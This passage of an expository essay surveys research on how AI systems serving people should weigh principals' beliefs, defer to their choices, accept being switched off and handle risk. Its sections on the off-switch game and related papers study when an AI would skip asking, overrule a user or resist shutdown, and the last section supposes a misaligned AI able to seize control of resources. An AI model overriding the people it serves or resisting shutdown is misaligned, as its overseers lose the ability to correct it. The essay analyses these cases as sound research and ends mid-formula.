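Disagreement about how the world works in general changes people's influence more drastically. Suppose Ana is sure that 60% of patients respond to some treatment, Ben is sure that 50% do, and neither will revise their figure. If 60 of the first 100 patients respond, Ana's weight rises to 0.88. If 180 of the first 300 respond, it rises above 0.99, and Ben has almost no say in anything the AI does. If Ben had initially given Ana's figure even a 10% probability, his weight could never have fallen below about 0.09.

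Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a simple AI of this kind and had it cross a grid representing a frozen lake. One principal wanted it to reach goal 1 and was certain that every move would succeed. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that each move had a 20% chance of slipping in the wrong direction. When every move succeeded, the AI first headed for goal 2, but after eight successes it turned towards goal 1. The first principal had given eight successes in a row a probability of 1 and the second about 0.17, so the ratio of their weights had shifted about sixfold in the first principal's favour.

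When the researchers made the ice slippery, the AI's first move went wrong. The first principal had given this outcome a probability of 0, so their weight fell permanently to 0. This is a harsh penalty for being overconfident about ice, especially since the principal also loses their say over where the AI should go.

The name "negotiable reinforcement learning" is slightly misleading. The AI plans with models it has from the start and doesn't learn from rewards by trial and error, as one reviewer noted in the reviews published by NeurIPS (2018), the conference that accepted the paper.

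### An AI that pools beliefs and keeps fixed weights

Ana and Ben could instead ask for an AI that averages their probabilities of E, giving 0.5, and always counts their utilities equally. Once the test shows whether E is true, the average no longer matters. With equal weights, a full course for either patient scores 0.5 and sharing scores 0.6, so the AI shares whatever the test result.

| Policy | Test shows E | Test rules out E | Ana expects | Ben expects |
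|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights: always share | (0.6, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.6) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Shifting weights: drug goes to whoever was right | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Both patients therefore expect less from the AI with fixed weights. Other fixed weights don't help. If Ana's weight is above 0.6, she always gets the drug and Ben expects nothing. If it is exactly 0.6, the AI is indifferent between sharing the drug and giving it all to Ana, and might use the test result to break the tie, but Ben can't expect more than 0.6. *Servant of Many Masters* proves the same thing for two people who disagree about the colour of a cake that neither has seen. Each values half the cake at 20 and all of it at 30. Each expects 27 from an AI that gives the whole cake to whoever is right about the colour, and no AI with fixed weights can offer both that much.

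Sharing brings the higher total whatever the test shows, so the extra 0.3 that each patient expects exists only in their forecasts. Ana and Ben asked for the experimental intervention because of the same spurious unanimity, but here the AI creates the bet itself by making the choice of patient depend on a medically irrelevant fact.

### Why rivals might agree to it

Critch takes such bets seriously because people can refuse to share an AI. Suppose Ana and Ben could each get a treatment worth 0.7 elsewhere. They would turn down an AI that always shares the drug, since they expect only 0.6 from it, but both would accept one that shifts weights. In negotiation theory, the 0.7 is each person's "best alternative to a negotiated agreement".

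Critch is mainly concerned with the more dangerous alternatives to sharing an AI. Two nations that can't agree on what a shared AI should do might each build their own and race to finish first, leaving less time to make either system safe. If they disagree about how the future will go, both may prefer an AI that gives more influence to whoever turns out to be right over one that divides influence in fixed shares.

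However, the theorem doesn't determine what the starting weights should be. An AI that serves only one nation is also Pareto optimal, so the nations would still have to negotiate the weights.

They would also have to report their beliefs honestly. One NeurIPS reviewer thought the shifting weights would ensure this, because principals benefit from providing a model that fits the observations, but Critch lists misreporting among the unsolved problems. Ana and Ben's case supports him, because Ana can gain by understating her probability of E. Suppose she claims it is only 0.3. If the test shows E, her weight is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75, and she still gets the full course. If the test rules out E, her weight is 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.9) = 0.44, so the AI shares. By her real beliefs, she now expects 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96 instead of 0.9. Ben expects only 0.54, so he would have been better off with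 the AI that always shares.

Even honest principals may not satisfy the theorem's assumption that they know exactly where they disagree. In an interview with Filan (2020), Critch doubted that people often know this. He said that when a disagreement persists, a longer conversation can always uncover some confusion, or some information that only one side had. If so, the AI might be settling bets that rest on misunderstandings. Critch would like principals to share information first, perhaps with one giving up some weight in exchange for what the other knows.

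### When the loser wants to leave

Once the test shows E, Ben knows that he will get nothing from the AI but could get 0.7 elsewhere, so he will withdraw and take his share of the drug with him if he still can. Ana can foresee this, so she has little reason to accept the bet. *Servant of Many Masters* therefore says that such bets may help negotiations succeed only if the principals remain willing to keep to the contract after the bets are settled.

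Desai and colleagues looked for the moment when a losing principal might want to leave. At each step they ran 100 simulations of what the AI would do next if the losing principal's beliefs were true. The expected reward of the principal who wanted goal 2 stayed high until the AI changed direction, then fell sharply. On the slippery ice, the expected reward of the principal who wanted goal 1 fell after the first slip. These principals were sets of numbers in a program, so the experiment couldn't show whether real people would keep their word.

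The loser of the kidney toss was also tempted to back out, but had had a real chance of winning. If the disease worked by E all along, Ben never had one, so his complaint is stronger.

Another NeurIPS reviewer doubted that people would accept such an agreement even beforehand, since they often prefer a fair arrangement to a Pareto optimal one that favours somebody else. In the interview, Critch said that he doesn't regard the theorem as a recommendation. He could most easily imagine his paper doing harm if somebody simply ran the formula. People would then sign up because the AI looked excellent by their own beliefs, and those with false beliefs would lose badly. He thinks cooperation has to be balanced against fairness but doesn't claim to know how.

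As a compromise, the AI could toss a coin after the test, then share the drug on heads and settle the bet on tails. Ana and Ben would each expect 0.75 beforehand, still more than the 0.7 available elsewhere. After the test, the loser would expect 0.3 instead of nothing. This policy isn't Pareto optimal, because both patients would rather bet without the coin, but it may be easier to keep to.

### Should being right earn influence over values?

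Because Ben was wrong about E, an AI with shifting weights relies less on his medical opinions and also gives less weight to his recovery. His mistake is a good reason for the first change, but not for the second.

The best defence of this is that Ben agreed to it. If he knew he was staking his share of the drug on E, as people might bet money on trivia, he can't reasonably say that the AI ignored his interests. But this defence works much better for explicit bets than for bets hidden in a system's design. For example, few people who share a household robot would expect it to give their preferences less weight each time they misjudged the weather.

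Filan suggested that people already tolerate something similar in the stock market, which rewards whoever knows more about a company. Critch replied that many people object to it, citing the Occupy Wall Street protests. Such a market concentrates resources in institutions that can afford to predict well, and an AI that shifted weights could also concentrate influence over its goals in those institutions.

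Filan also noted that investors who know little can buy an index fund, which holds a share of the whole market. Similarly, a principal who always adopts the average of everyone's probabilities, weighted by each person's current influence, will keep the same influence whatever happens. But this protects only people who know they should distrust their own judgement, and they are probably not the ones most at risk.

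An AI can also reward good predictions without changing whose wishes count. In Dietrich's example with the two duellists, the average of their beliefs initially gives a probability of 0.5 that the first man is stronger, 0.1 that the second is stronger, and 0.4 that the second has a better weapon. They then learn that the second man doesn't have a better weapon. If the group applies Bayes' rule to its average, the first man's chance of winning becomes 0.83. If each man updates separately and the group averages the results, the chance becomes 0.72. With the utilities in the example, the group would approve the duel at 0.83 and reject it at 0.72.

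The figures differ because applying Bayes' rule to the average also shifts weight towards the better predictor. The first man had given the news a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.3, so the first man's beliefs now count for three quarters of the average. The men's utilities keep their original weights. Dietrich doesn't shift weight in this way, because his rules may use only people's current beliefs and not their record of predictions. His geometric averages give the same result whether a group updates before or after combining its members' beliefs. *Consensus in Motion* (2025) also considers this a plausible requirement.

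An AI that shifted weight only between beliefs would listen to Ana about the disease and still share the drug equally. It would offer each patient only 0.6, so the two might go elsewhere. *Bayesian social aggregation with accumulating evidence* (Pivato 2022) gives a principled reason to accept this drawback. Its condition requires a planner to follow unanimous preferences only if they remain stable in the long run as people learn more. Ana and Ben's shared wish to bet disappears as soon as the test result arrives, so the condition doesn't require the planner to follow it. Pivato shows that a planner who meets the condition must be utilitarian, but the condition doesn't determine how the planner's beliefs should relate to everyone else's.

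## What if the AI knows more than the person it serves?

An AI that serves only one person doesn't have to weigh her influence against anyone else's, but the two can still disagree about the facts. Suppose Ana must choose between an intervention and a safe option. Success is worth 1 to her, failure 0, and the safe option 0.6. She gives the intervention a 0.9 chance of success, while the AI gives it 0.3.

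If the AI follows Ana's choice, it intervenes, because she assigns the intervention an expected utility of 0.9. If it combines her utilities with its own probability, the expected utility is only 0.3, so it does not intervene.

Ex ante and ex post deference, as defined so far, don't conflict here. The intervention has a better outcome than the alternative if it succeeds and a worse one if it fails, so neither option statewise dominates the other, and an AI that does what Ana asks satisfies both requirements. The full-information argument doesn't apply either, since the AI can't tell what an all-knowing adviser would recommend. The two requirements conflict only if the AI must also maximise expected utility using its own probabilities, as economists' usual ex post criterion requires. To justify declining Ana's request, the AI has to claim that it knows more than she does.

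### Whose beliefs, and whose attitude to risk?

If Ana doesn't maximise expected utility, her attitude to risk matters too. Suppose she follows Buchak's rule and squares the probability of success, while the AI is neutral about risk. The utilities now stand for her welfare. The AI can value the intervention in four ways:

| | Ana's attitude to risk | The AI's attitude to risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's belief (0.9) | 0.81 | 0.9 |
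| The AI's belief (0.3) | 0.09 | 0.3 |

With these numbers, only the choice of belief matters. But if the AI's probability were 0.7, the values in the bottom row would be 0.49 and 0.7. An AI that used its own belief and attitude would then intervene, as Ana asked, even though she would prefer the safe option if she shared its belief.

Ex ante deference uses Ana's belief and her attitude to risk. Her informed choice would combine that attitude with the belief she would hold if she had all the evidence, which may differ from the AI's belief. An AI that replaces both her belief and her attitude with its own keeps only her ranking of outcomes. The hardest combination to defend is her belief with the AI's attitude, because the AI then accepts her view of the facts but overrides her on how much risk to take.

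### When telling Ana the evidence is enough

Suppose Ana and the AI both started with a probability of 0.9 that the intervention works, and the AI then saw trial results that were 21 times as likely if it fails as if it works. The results turn odds of 9 to 1 into odds of 9 to 21, a probability of 0.3. If the AI shows Ana the results and she accepts them, she will also move to 0.3 and ask for the safe option, so the AI won't need to overrule her.

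But Ana may know things that the AI doesn't, such as how she reacted to a similar drug. Suppose both started at 0.5 and then learned different, independent facts. Hers moved the odds to 9 to 1 in favour of success, and the AI's moved them to 3 to 7. Together, the facts give odds of 27 to 7, or a probability of about 0.79. The informed choice is to intervene, even with Ana's caution, since 0.79 squared is about 0.63. An AI that treated its own belief as the informed one would have declined.

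Sharing evidence doesn't always produce agreement. If the AI's results were only twice as likely if the intervention failed as if it succeeded, Ana's probability of success would fall from 0.9 to 0.82, and she would still want the intervention. The AI could remain at 0.3 because it started out more pessimistic, and it would have no more evidence to share. Ana may also distrust the evidence or have no time to consider it. An AI that chooses which facts to show her could also win her agreement without informing her.

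### Assistance games

In an assistance game, too, the AI serves one person and must work out what she wants. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* lists three principles behind such games: the AI's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

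These principles don't settle what the AI should do for Ana, because her preference for the intervention depends partly on her beliefs. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty* models an AI that learns how much the human values each option, without separating beliefs from tastes. That AI would learn that Ana values the intervention at 0.9 and carry it out.

An AI might also wrongly assume that Ana shares its beliefs. If she asked for an intervention that the AI thought had a 0.3 chance of success, it would infer that she valued the safe option at less than 0.3. It would do what she asked this time, but it might later deny her safe options that she would much rather have.

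The AI's starting beliefs about the goal can also do harm. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, give an example in which a human and a robot stack blocks into one of two shapes. The only good next move for the shape the human wants is to place a block at the side, while for the other shape the side and the top are equally good. The robot assumes that she moves as if she were working alone, so a block at the side is twice as likely if she wants the first shape. If the robot initially gave that shape a probability below one third, the probability is still below one half after her move. The robot then builds the wrong shape, and no move of hers can prevent this. A robot that expects her to choose moves partly to inform it can avoid this problem.

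### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when an AI that wants to maximise a human's utility would let her stop it. Their game works as follows:

1. The AI considers an action that is worth U to the human. She knows U, but the AI has only a probability distribution over it.
2. The AI can act at once, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also propose the action and wait.
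3. If it waits, the human either allows the action, which yields U, or switches the AI off, which yields 0.

A rational human allows the action if U is at least 0. Waiting therefore yields U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative, so it is never worse than acting or switching off. Compared with the better of those two, the AI's expected gain from waiting is the smaller of two amounts:

P(U > 0) · E[U | U > 0] and P(U < 0) · E[−U | U < 0]

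The gain is positive whenever the AI thinks that U could be either positive or negative.

Neth (2025) illustrates this in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* with an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. An AI assistant must decide whether to book an expensive hotel for a woman named Alice, and it considers every value of U between −40 and 60 equally likely. Booking at once has an expected utility of 10. If the assistant asks first, Alice has a 60% chance of approving, and the hotel is then worth 30 to her on average, so asking has an expected utility of 18. If U instead lies between −10 and 90, booking has an expected utility of 40 and asking 40.5. The assistant still asks, but it gains only 0.5 by doing so, compared with 8 in the first case.

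The argument depends on the human choosing well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the child switch it off. They prove that an AI that is certain of U has a reason to wait only if the human is perfectly rational. If the human is imperfect, the AI has to weigh its uncertainty against her tendency to make mistakes.

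An AI that is sure of its 0.3 estimate will think Ana is about to make a mistake. By its calculation, letting her decide would leave her 0.3 worse off, the difference between 0.6 and 0.3. But according to a footnote in the paper, humans and AIs may have different information, and an AI that lacks some key fact may do something the human knows to be disastrous. Ana's request could therefore be evidence that the intervention would work. If she is more than 3.5 times as likely to ask for it when it would work as when it would fail, her request should raise the AI's probability above 0.6, which gives the AI a reason to do as she asks even by its own calculation.

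### When each knows something the other does not

In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) extended the game to cases where both the human and the AI have private information. They found that the AI may then do better by sometimes not asking, even if the human is perfectly rational and the AI wants only what is good for her.

In their example, a woman wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether its code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

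| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always asks without saying which code it has, the woman should approve only on version 2.0, which gives an average of 1. If it runs legacy code without asking and asks only when it has modern code, the average is 1.75. But if it could tell her which code it had, she would approve exactly the two combinations that work, and the average would be 2.

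Garber and colleagues prove that if one side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can make the decision with no loss. This is a strong reason for an AI to explain its evidence to Ana and then let her choose, at least if she understands the evidence and interprets it as the AI does. Partial remedies are less reliable, since in some cases giving the human more information or allowing limited communication makes it optimal for the AI to defer less.

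The theorem also implies that an AI never needs to ask Ana if it already knows everything relevant that she knows, including what she wants. The off-switch game gives such an AI no reason to respect her choice for its own sake.

### Neth's two objections

Neth argues that an AI may not defer even if it is uncertain about human preferences, partly because it may not value learning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare waiting for the human to gathering free information. The statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation, but his theorem assumes that the AI maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. Exact updating is often computationally intractable, and a sensible AI would allow for faults in its own machinery.

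An AI that follows Buchak's rule may also avoid information. Suppose it squares probabilities, as Ana does, and gives the intervention a 0.7 chance of success. It values the intervention at 0.49, so it prefers the safe option, which it values at 0.6. Suppose it can also run a free test that is right 70% of the time. After a good result, the intervention's probability of success would be 0.84 and the AI would intervene. After a bad result, it would choose the safe option. Before the test, this plan has a 49% chance of yielding 1, a 42% chance of 0.6 and a 9% chance of 0. Its risk-weighted value is 0.91² × 0.6 + 0.49² × 0.4, or about 0.593. That is less than 0.6, so the AI would rather not run the test.

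This objection is weaker against the original game, where a rational human's answer is never wrong and the AI always carries it out. Waiting is then at least as good as the alternatives whatever U turns out to be, so an AI with almost any attitude to risk should wait. The objection is stronger when answers can mislead or when the AI can still decide for itself after hearing them.

Neth's other reason is that human signals can mislead. The AI might mishear Alice, or she might be deceiving it or herself about what she wants. If her answer is wrong with probability ε in the second hotel case, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε. Booking at once is worth 40, so the assistant stops deferring once ε exceeds about 1.2%. At 2%, even hearing her answer first would gain it nothing, because it would book the hotel whatever she said.

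The assistant acts sensibly if it has good reason to think Alice will like the hotel. But designers hoped that uncertainty would make an AI defer even if they had described human preferences badly. Neth shows that designers still have to get the AI's initial probabilities right, which may be just as hard. An AI with strange initial beliefs could treat every objection as a misleading signal.

### Human mistakes and options people cannot compare

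Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, add a step in which the human first sends the AI a set of comparisons between options. The AI uses these choices to estimate how much she values a new option and the status quo. It can then carry out the new option, do nothing or let her decide.

The human may be *boundedly rational*, meaning that she chooses sensibly within the limits of her abilities. In the main model, random noise affects her valuations, so she sometimes picks the worse of two similar options. Benavoli and colleagues prove the following:

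| | AI certain of her utilities | AI uncertain of her utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Rational human | Deferring is as good as the best alternative | Deferring is always optimal |
| Boundedly rational human | Deferring is never optimal | It depends on the noise and the AI's uncertainty |

For example, suppose the AI is certain that the new option is worth 1 more than the status quo, and that the noise in the human's valuation of each option has a standard deviation of 1. The human picks the better option about 76% of the time, so letting her decide loses 0.24 in value on average. If asking her itself loses any value, an AI that is certain won't defer even to a rational human.

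In 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy comparisons, an AI that kept only its best estimate of the human's utilities never deferred. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that AI systems should represent their uncertainty, which ordinary neural networks that output a single estimate don't do. But the mistakes in their model are random, so their results don't show how an AI should handle a stable false belief. Ana would give the intervention a 0.9 chance every time, so an AI that learned from her choices would treat her error as part of what the intervention is worth to her.

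People may also be unable to compare two options. Ana might not know how to rank a longer life with severe side effects against a shorter, more comfortable one, because each is better by one of her standards. If the AI forces her to choose, she may answer differently on different days. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty* argues that the AI will then mistake her for someone who chooses badly, which gives it less reason to defer. The AI should let her say that she can't compare the options. Benavoli and colleagues get much the same four results when the human has several utility functions. They expect an AI to defer more often in that case, because several functions are harder to estimate than one.

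### When should Ana let the AI decide?

Ana could also decide in advance to leave the choice to the AI. Delegating is itself a risky option, so if she tells the AI to use its own judgement and it declines the intervention, it still defers to her ex ante.

In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) study when it is rational to delegate to an AI. The answer depends on how accurate the AI's beliefs are, how closely its values match the principal's, and its *reach*, the decisions and options open to it. The principal may be uncertain about all three.

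A person needs a great deal of trust in an AI to delegate every possible decision to it. If the AI shares her values, she must "totally trust" it, meaning that whenever she learns that it expects some quantity to be at least a certain amount, she must expect at least that amount too. If Ana totally trusted the AI, she would lower her own estimate to 0.3 or below on hearing the AI's, so if she stays at 0.9, she doesn't totally trust it. Herrmann and colleagues show that when the AI's values may also differ from the person's, she must also come to agree with its preferences between options once she learns what it believes and wants.

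Delegating a particular kind of decision requires much less. In one example, a box contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, and the principal can open it or leave it closed. On her own, she always opens it, for an average of 2. An adviser can rule out one of the wrong values before choosing for her. If he shared her values, his choices would bring her 2.33 on average. But he values an open box at either 4 more or 3 less than she does, with equal probability, which reduces her average to about 1.92, slightly less than she gets on her own.

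Access to more options can make up for such differences. In another example, the principal has access to three boxes and makes an average of 0.67 per box by choosing well. An adviser who also has access to two better boxes makes 1.9, so the principal gains even after paying him a fee of 1. But an AI with access to more options could also encounter much worse ones, so greater access is not by itself a reason to delegate.

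Another example is less convincing. The principal refuses a box that contains −$400, $25, $100 or $225, and Herrmann and colleagues conclude that she should pay $50 to an adviser with a different attitude to risk. His choices earn her only about $23 on average before the fee, so she would do better to refuse every box. The adviser scores well under their rule because it counts a missed gain twice, once as an error and once as a gain not made.

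### Acting on Ana's error or on the AI's

If the AI intervenes and 0.3 was the right figure, Ana's expected utility is 0.3 lower than it would have been with the safe option. If it doesn't intervene and 0.9 was right, she also loses 0.3. Because the two losses are equal, a risk-neutral AI should follow her if her figure is more likely to be right.

The AI has to judge for itself whether it knows more than the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident AI will be hard to correct, while an underconfident one will be of little use. An AI that is wrongly sure of its 0.3 will probably be just as sure that Ana is mistaken. A better test than the AI's confidence is how often interventions have succeeded in past cases where a patient and the AI disagreed in this way. If more than 60% succeeded, the patients were right to ask for them.

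Overruling patients also makes such a record harder to build. If the AI follows Ana's choice and she is wrong, the intervention will probably fail, and both can learn from the result. If it declines and she was right, nobody finds out that it made a mistake, and the same system may refuse thousands of other patients for the same bad reason. But if failure would permanently harm Ana, she would learn of her mistake too late to avoid that harm.

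## Whose attitude to risk should an AI agent act on?

Ana and her AI may agree about the facts and about how good each outcome would be for her, and still choose differently because Ana is cautious and the AI is neutral about risk. It seems natural for an AI acting for Ana to be as cautious as she is, although its developer may run thousands of copies, and caution that suits a single decision can reduce the total benefit across all the copies' decisions.

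In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma (2022) calls this the *moral proxy problem*. An artificial agent may stand in for its user or for the person whose job it has taken over. It may also stand in for the designers or regulators who control the behavior of many such agents.

### One rescue or ten thousand

In Thoma's main example, an AI runs a rescue centre and can send its team to one of two accidents. At the first, the team is certain to save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. A risk-neutral AI chooses the second accident because the expected number of people saved is higher (1.5 rather than one). Thoma thinks that many human coordinators would choose the first, and that doing so would be neither irrational nor immoral.

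She then imagines someone who has to settle 100 such cases at once and make the same choice in each. If the team always takes the safe option, it saves 100 people. If it always gambles and the results are independent, it saves 150 on average and has only about a 0.04% chance of saving fewer than 100, so playing safe now looks unreasonable.

The number of cases needed depends on the odds. Thoma also considers a version in which the chance of saving three people is 34%, so the team expects to save 1.02 people by gambling, barely more than one.

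| Number of cases | Chance that gambling saves fewer people, at 50% | The same, at 34% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 66% |
| 10 | 17% | 54% |
| 100 | 0.04% | 46% |
| 10,000 | Practically 0 | 8% |

With the poorer odds, a rescue centre that handles 100 such cases still has little reason to gamble, but a company whose software handles a million has a very good reason to.

The argument also works only if the results are independent, which is doubtful for copies of one AI. Suppose the gamble relies on a new cutting tool that will work either at every accident or at none, with a 50% chance of each. A hundred gambles will save either 300 people or nobody, so they are just as risky as one. The same is true if every copy of the AI overestimates its chances for the same reason.

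### The user, the designer and the people at risk

Thoma contrasts the user's point of view with the designer's, but in her example neither the user nor the designer is among the people who need rescuing. Suppose that four people know that one of them will be in the first accident and three in the second, but not who will be where. If the team goes to the first accident, each has a 25% chance of rescue, and if it goes to the second, each has a 37.5% chance. All four want it to go to the second, however cautious they are, because each will either live or die and a higher chance of living is better on any sensible attitude to risk. Ex ante deference to them therefore requires the gamble even if the case never comes up again, and only the coordinator could prefer the first accident out of caution.

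Thoma's other example works the same way. If a self-driving car stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing a pedestrian. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car. Its own passenger is safe either way and might prefer that it stay in its lane, to rule out two deaths. But if the other three people didn't yet know which of them would be the pedestrian, each would face a 0.1% risk of death if the car stayed in its lane and about 0.07% if it moved, so they would all want it to move.

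Once people know where they are, they disagree, so ex ante deference doesn't require any particular choice. Even so, it is hard to see why the passenger's attitude to risk should determine which strangers the car endangers.

The case for acting on a patient's attitude to risk is much stronger when the AI is choosing her own treatment. Suppose each of 10,000 patients can have a safe treatment that brings 1 unit of welfare, or a risky one that brings 3 units with a probability of 50% and otherwise nothing. If they all follow Buchak's risk-weighted rule and square the probability, the risky treatment is worth only 0.75 to each, so they all prefer the safe one. Ex ante deference requires the AI to provide the safe treatment, although giving everyone the risky one is almost certain to produce more total welfare.

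Statewise dominance doesn't require an AI that adds up welfare to overrule these patients, because there is a tiny chance that the risky treatment will fail for nearly everyone. If exactly half of them were sure to respond, however, the risky treatment's total would be 15,000 against 10,000 in every state, and ex ante and ex post deference would conflict. The two cases differ very little in practice, so many independent decisions can bring an AI arbitrarily close to this conflict even if none of them involves it individually.

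Thoma doesn't choose between the user and the designer. She thinks respect for reasonable disagreement favours letting users set their own level of risk. It also seems unfair to hold users responsible for a gamble they would have refused. But designers make thousands of decisions at once and can hardly ignore the combined results. Thoma adds that a common rule wouldn't benefit every user, as it would in a coordination problem, because making all the other cars risk-neutral doesn't improve the options of a cautious user's own car. If designers decide, they will also gain control over choices that people used to make for themselves.

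### Representatives and tools

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), written for the research organisation Rethink Priorities with a grant from OpenAI, distinguishes "proxy agents", which copy their user's attitude to risk, from "off-the-shelf tools", whose attitude the developer sets or limits. An assistant that writes emails in someone's name represents that person and should act much as they would, while an investment program may be only a tool for making money.

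The choice between these models depends partly on why people care about risk. Suppose a financial adviser stakes a cautious client's savings on a wild bet and wins, leaving her slightly richer than a safe investment would have. If she cares about risk only because it affects how much money she ends up with, she seems to have lost nothing, but if she minds being exposed to risk, the adviser has harmed her despite the profit. Even in the first case, she can object that the adviser chose badly and got lucky, so the good outcome doesn't show that he was right to ignore her caution.

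A tool can still leave its user some choice. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce a table of three model portfolios from the broker Charles Schwab. Between 1970 and 2014, $10,000 would have grown to about $390,000 in the cautious portfolio and $892,000 in the aggressive one. The cautious portfolio's largest loss was 14%, compared with 44% for the aggressive one. Investors who see such figures can choose between overall results without approving every trade.

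One person can have conflicting attitudes to a single bet and to a series of them. Many people would refuse a coin toss that would win them $1,000 or lose them $750, yet would accept 100 such tosses. Each toss gains $125 on average, and 100 independent tosses lose money overall only about 7% of the time. If an AI asked such a user to approve each toss separately, and she refused each one as she would a single bet, she would never get the series she wanted. If the AI will make many such decisions for her, and she can afford the losses along the way, her preference about the series is the better guide.

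### Measuring a user's attitude to risk

An AI can copy Ana's attitude to risk only if it can find out what it is. Economists often measure such attitudes by asking people to choose between two gambles. In an experiment by Holt and Laury that Clatterbuck and colleagues describe, people chose between option A, which paid $2.00 or $1.60, and option B, which paid $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher payment was 10% for both options in the first pair and rose by ten percentage points with each new pair. A risk-neutral person would pick A four times and then switch to B. Depending on the conditions, between 56% and 81% of participants were risk-averse, meaning they switched later.

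Such tests show that caution is common, but they are a poor way to calibrate an AI to one person. The results change with the size of the stakes, the probabilities and how the question is asked. The same person may buy both insurance and lottery tickets. No formal theory, including Buchak's, fits everybody, so Clatterbuck and colleagues advise developers against designing an AI to assume that any one of them correctly describes its user.

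Asking people directly how willing they are to take risks seems to work better. In a survey of about 22,000 Germans, the answers gave a fairly reliable estimate of people's general tendencies, and self-reports also predicted choices in experiments with real money. People's past behavior is also better evidence than their stated choices in an imaginary lottery.

These findings affect how developers should train an AI. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare three methods:

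| Method | What the AI learns from | Main weakness for attitudes to risk |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | What the user has done | Records may omit the options the user rejected |
| Instructions | What users say about themselves | Descriptions such as "cautious" are coarse |
| Preference modelling | Choices between options | Choices between lotteries are unreliable |

Preference modelling is the most widely used way to adjust language models with human feedback, but for attitudes to risk it tends to rely on the weakest data. Clatterbuck and colleagues therefore see some reason to prefer instructions or imitation. But instructions leave much unspecified. If Ana tells an AI to be cautious, she hasn't said whether she wants to reach the airport two hours early or three. After a missed flight, the AI could ask her whether a 20% risk of missing it had been acceptable. Her answer would reveal more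 about her attitude to risk than a complaint about the result.

If the AI knows nothing about a user, Buchak suggests that it should assume the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk. She gives the example of a driver who finds that the seat belts in the back of her car are broken. The driver needs her passengers' permission to set off anyway, but she doesn't need their permission to fix the belts and arrive late. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that excessive caution can also do harm, for example by depriving an investor of future income. Treating a loss as worse than an equal missed gain already assumes a cautious attitude, so it can't show that caution is the neutral default.

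### Limits for reckless users

Under one design in the study, "deference with guardrails", the AI copies its user's attitude to risk unless that attitude is unreasonable. For example, a self-driving car shouldn't go 30 mph over the speed limit because its owner likes to take chances. Clatterbuck and colleagues also ask whether a company should offer an investment assistant that might put everything into lottery tickets or fashionable cryptocurrencies. They give no general threshold, because the right limit depends on the stakes and the kind of decision.

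The limits in these two examples need different justifications. The speeding car endangers other people, who haven't agreed to the risk. The investor may endanger only her own savings, so a limit restricts her for her own good, and Clatterbuck and colleagues acknowledge that such paternalism is controversial. Developers also have a legitimate interest in limits that protect them from lawsuits and bad publicity, but those limits aren't necessarily good for the user.

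Limiting an agent's boldness isn't enough either, because the developer also has to specify which results its caution applies to. Suppose a passenger is extremely averse to arriving late. Her car might calculate that speeding gives her the best chance of being on time. If it sped, it would be acting on her caution about lateness while being reckless about everything else.

### Matching the person responsible

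Paté-Cornell (2025) argues in *Alignment of AI Systems' Risk Attitudes, and Four Real-Life Examples* that an AI's attitude to risk must match the decision-maker's. Facts can usually be checked, but she thinks there is no "right" attitude to risk. Designers therefore need to know the decision-maker's attitude and be able to change the AI's.

In her medical case, a woman had a mammogram with a slight flaw in the image and then a needle biopsy that found nothing. An AI system still recommended a surgical test. The woman was less averse to the risk of missing a cancer than the system was, and she declined the test after getting a second opinion. Twenty-five years later, she was free of cancer.

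The good result doesn't prove that she chose well, since a foolish gamble can succeed. She also knew more than the AI about her health and her family's medical history. Her refusal may therefore have come from different beliefs as well as a different attitude to risk, and an AI that copied only her attitude might still have recommended surgery.

The other cases show how hard it can be to identify whose attitude counts, or to match it:

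- A commander may want to delay a counterattack to give diplomacy a chance, while an autonomous drone would respond at once. Paté-Cornell says that commanders must be able to stop such systems, but she acknowledges that this could make the systems vulnerable and ineffective.
- A skipper can help set the attitude of a racing yacht's AI before the start, but may want to take more risks during the race if a competitor does unexpectedly well.
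- A self-driving car could have a knob for its passenger's aversion to risk. If the car crashed while the knob was at a bold setting, it might be unclear who was liable.

The skipper's case is the easiest, because the team has chosen to compete and accepts most of the risks. A commander's decision, however, may affect a whole country. Matching the AI's attitude to risk to the commander's makes it clear who is in charge, but it doesn't mean the AI defers to the people whose lives are at stake.

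### Caution as a safety measure

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (June 2026) proposes making AIs risk-averse about the resources they control for themselves, such as money or computing power, whatever their users' attitudes to risk are. For example, such an AI would prefer a certain $40 to a 50% chance of $100.

The reason for making an AI risk-averse is safety. Suppose an AI has goals its developers didn't intend and a 50% chance of seizing control of the universe's resources. If it is risk-neutral about resources, people would have to offer it more than half of them to get it to cooperate. A sufficiently risk-averse AI would cooperate in return for a small share.

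Forethought recommends the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

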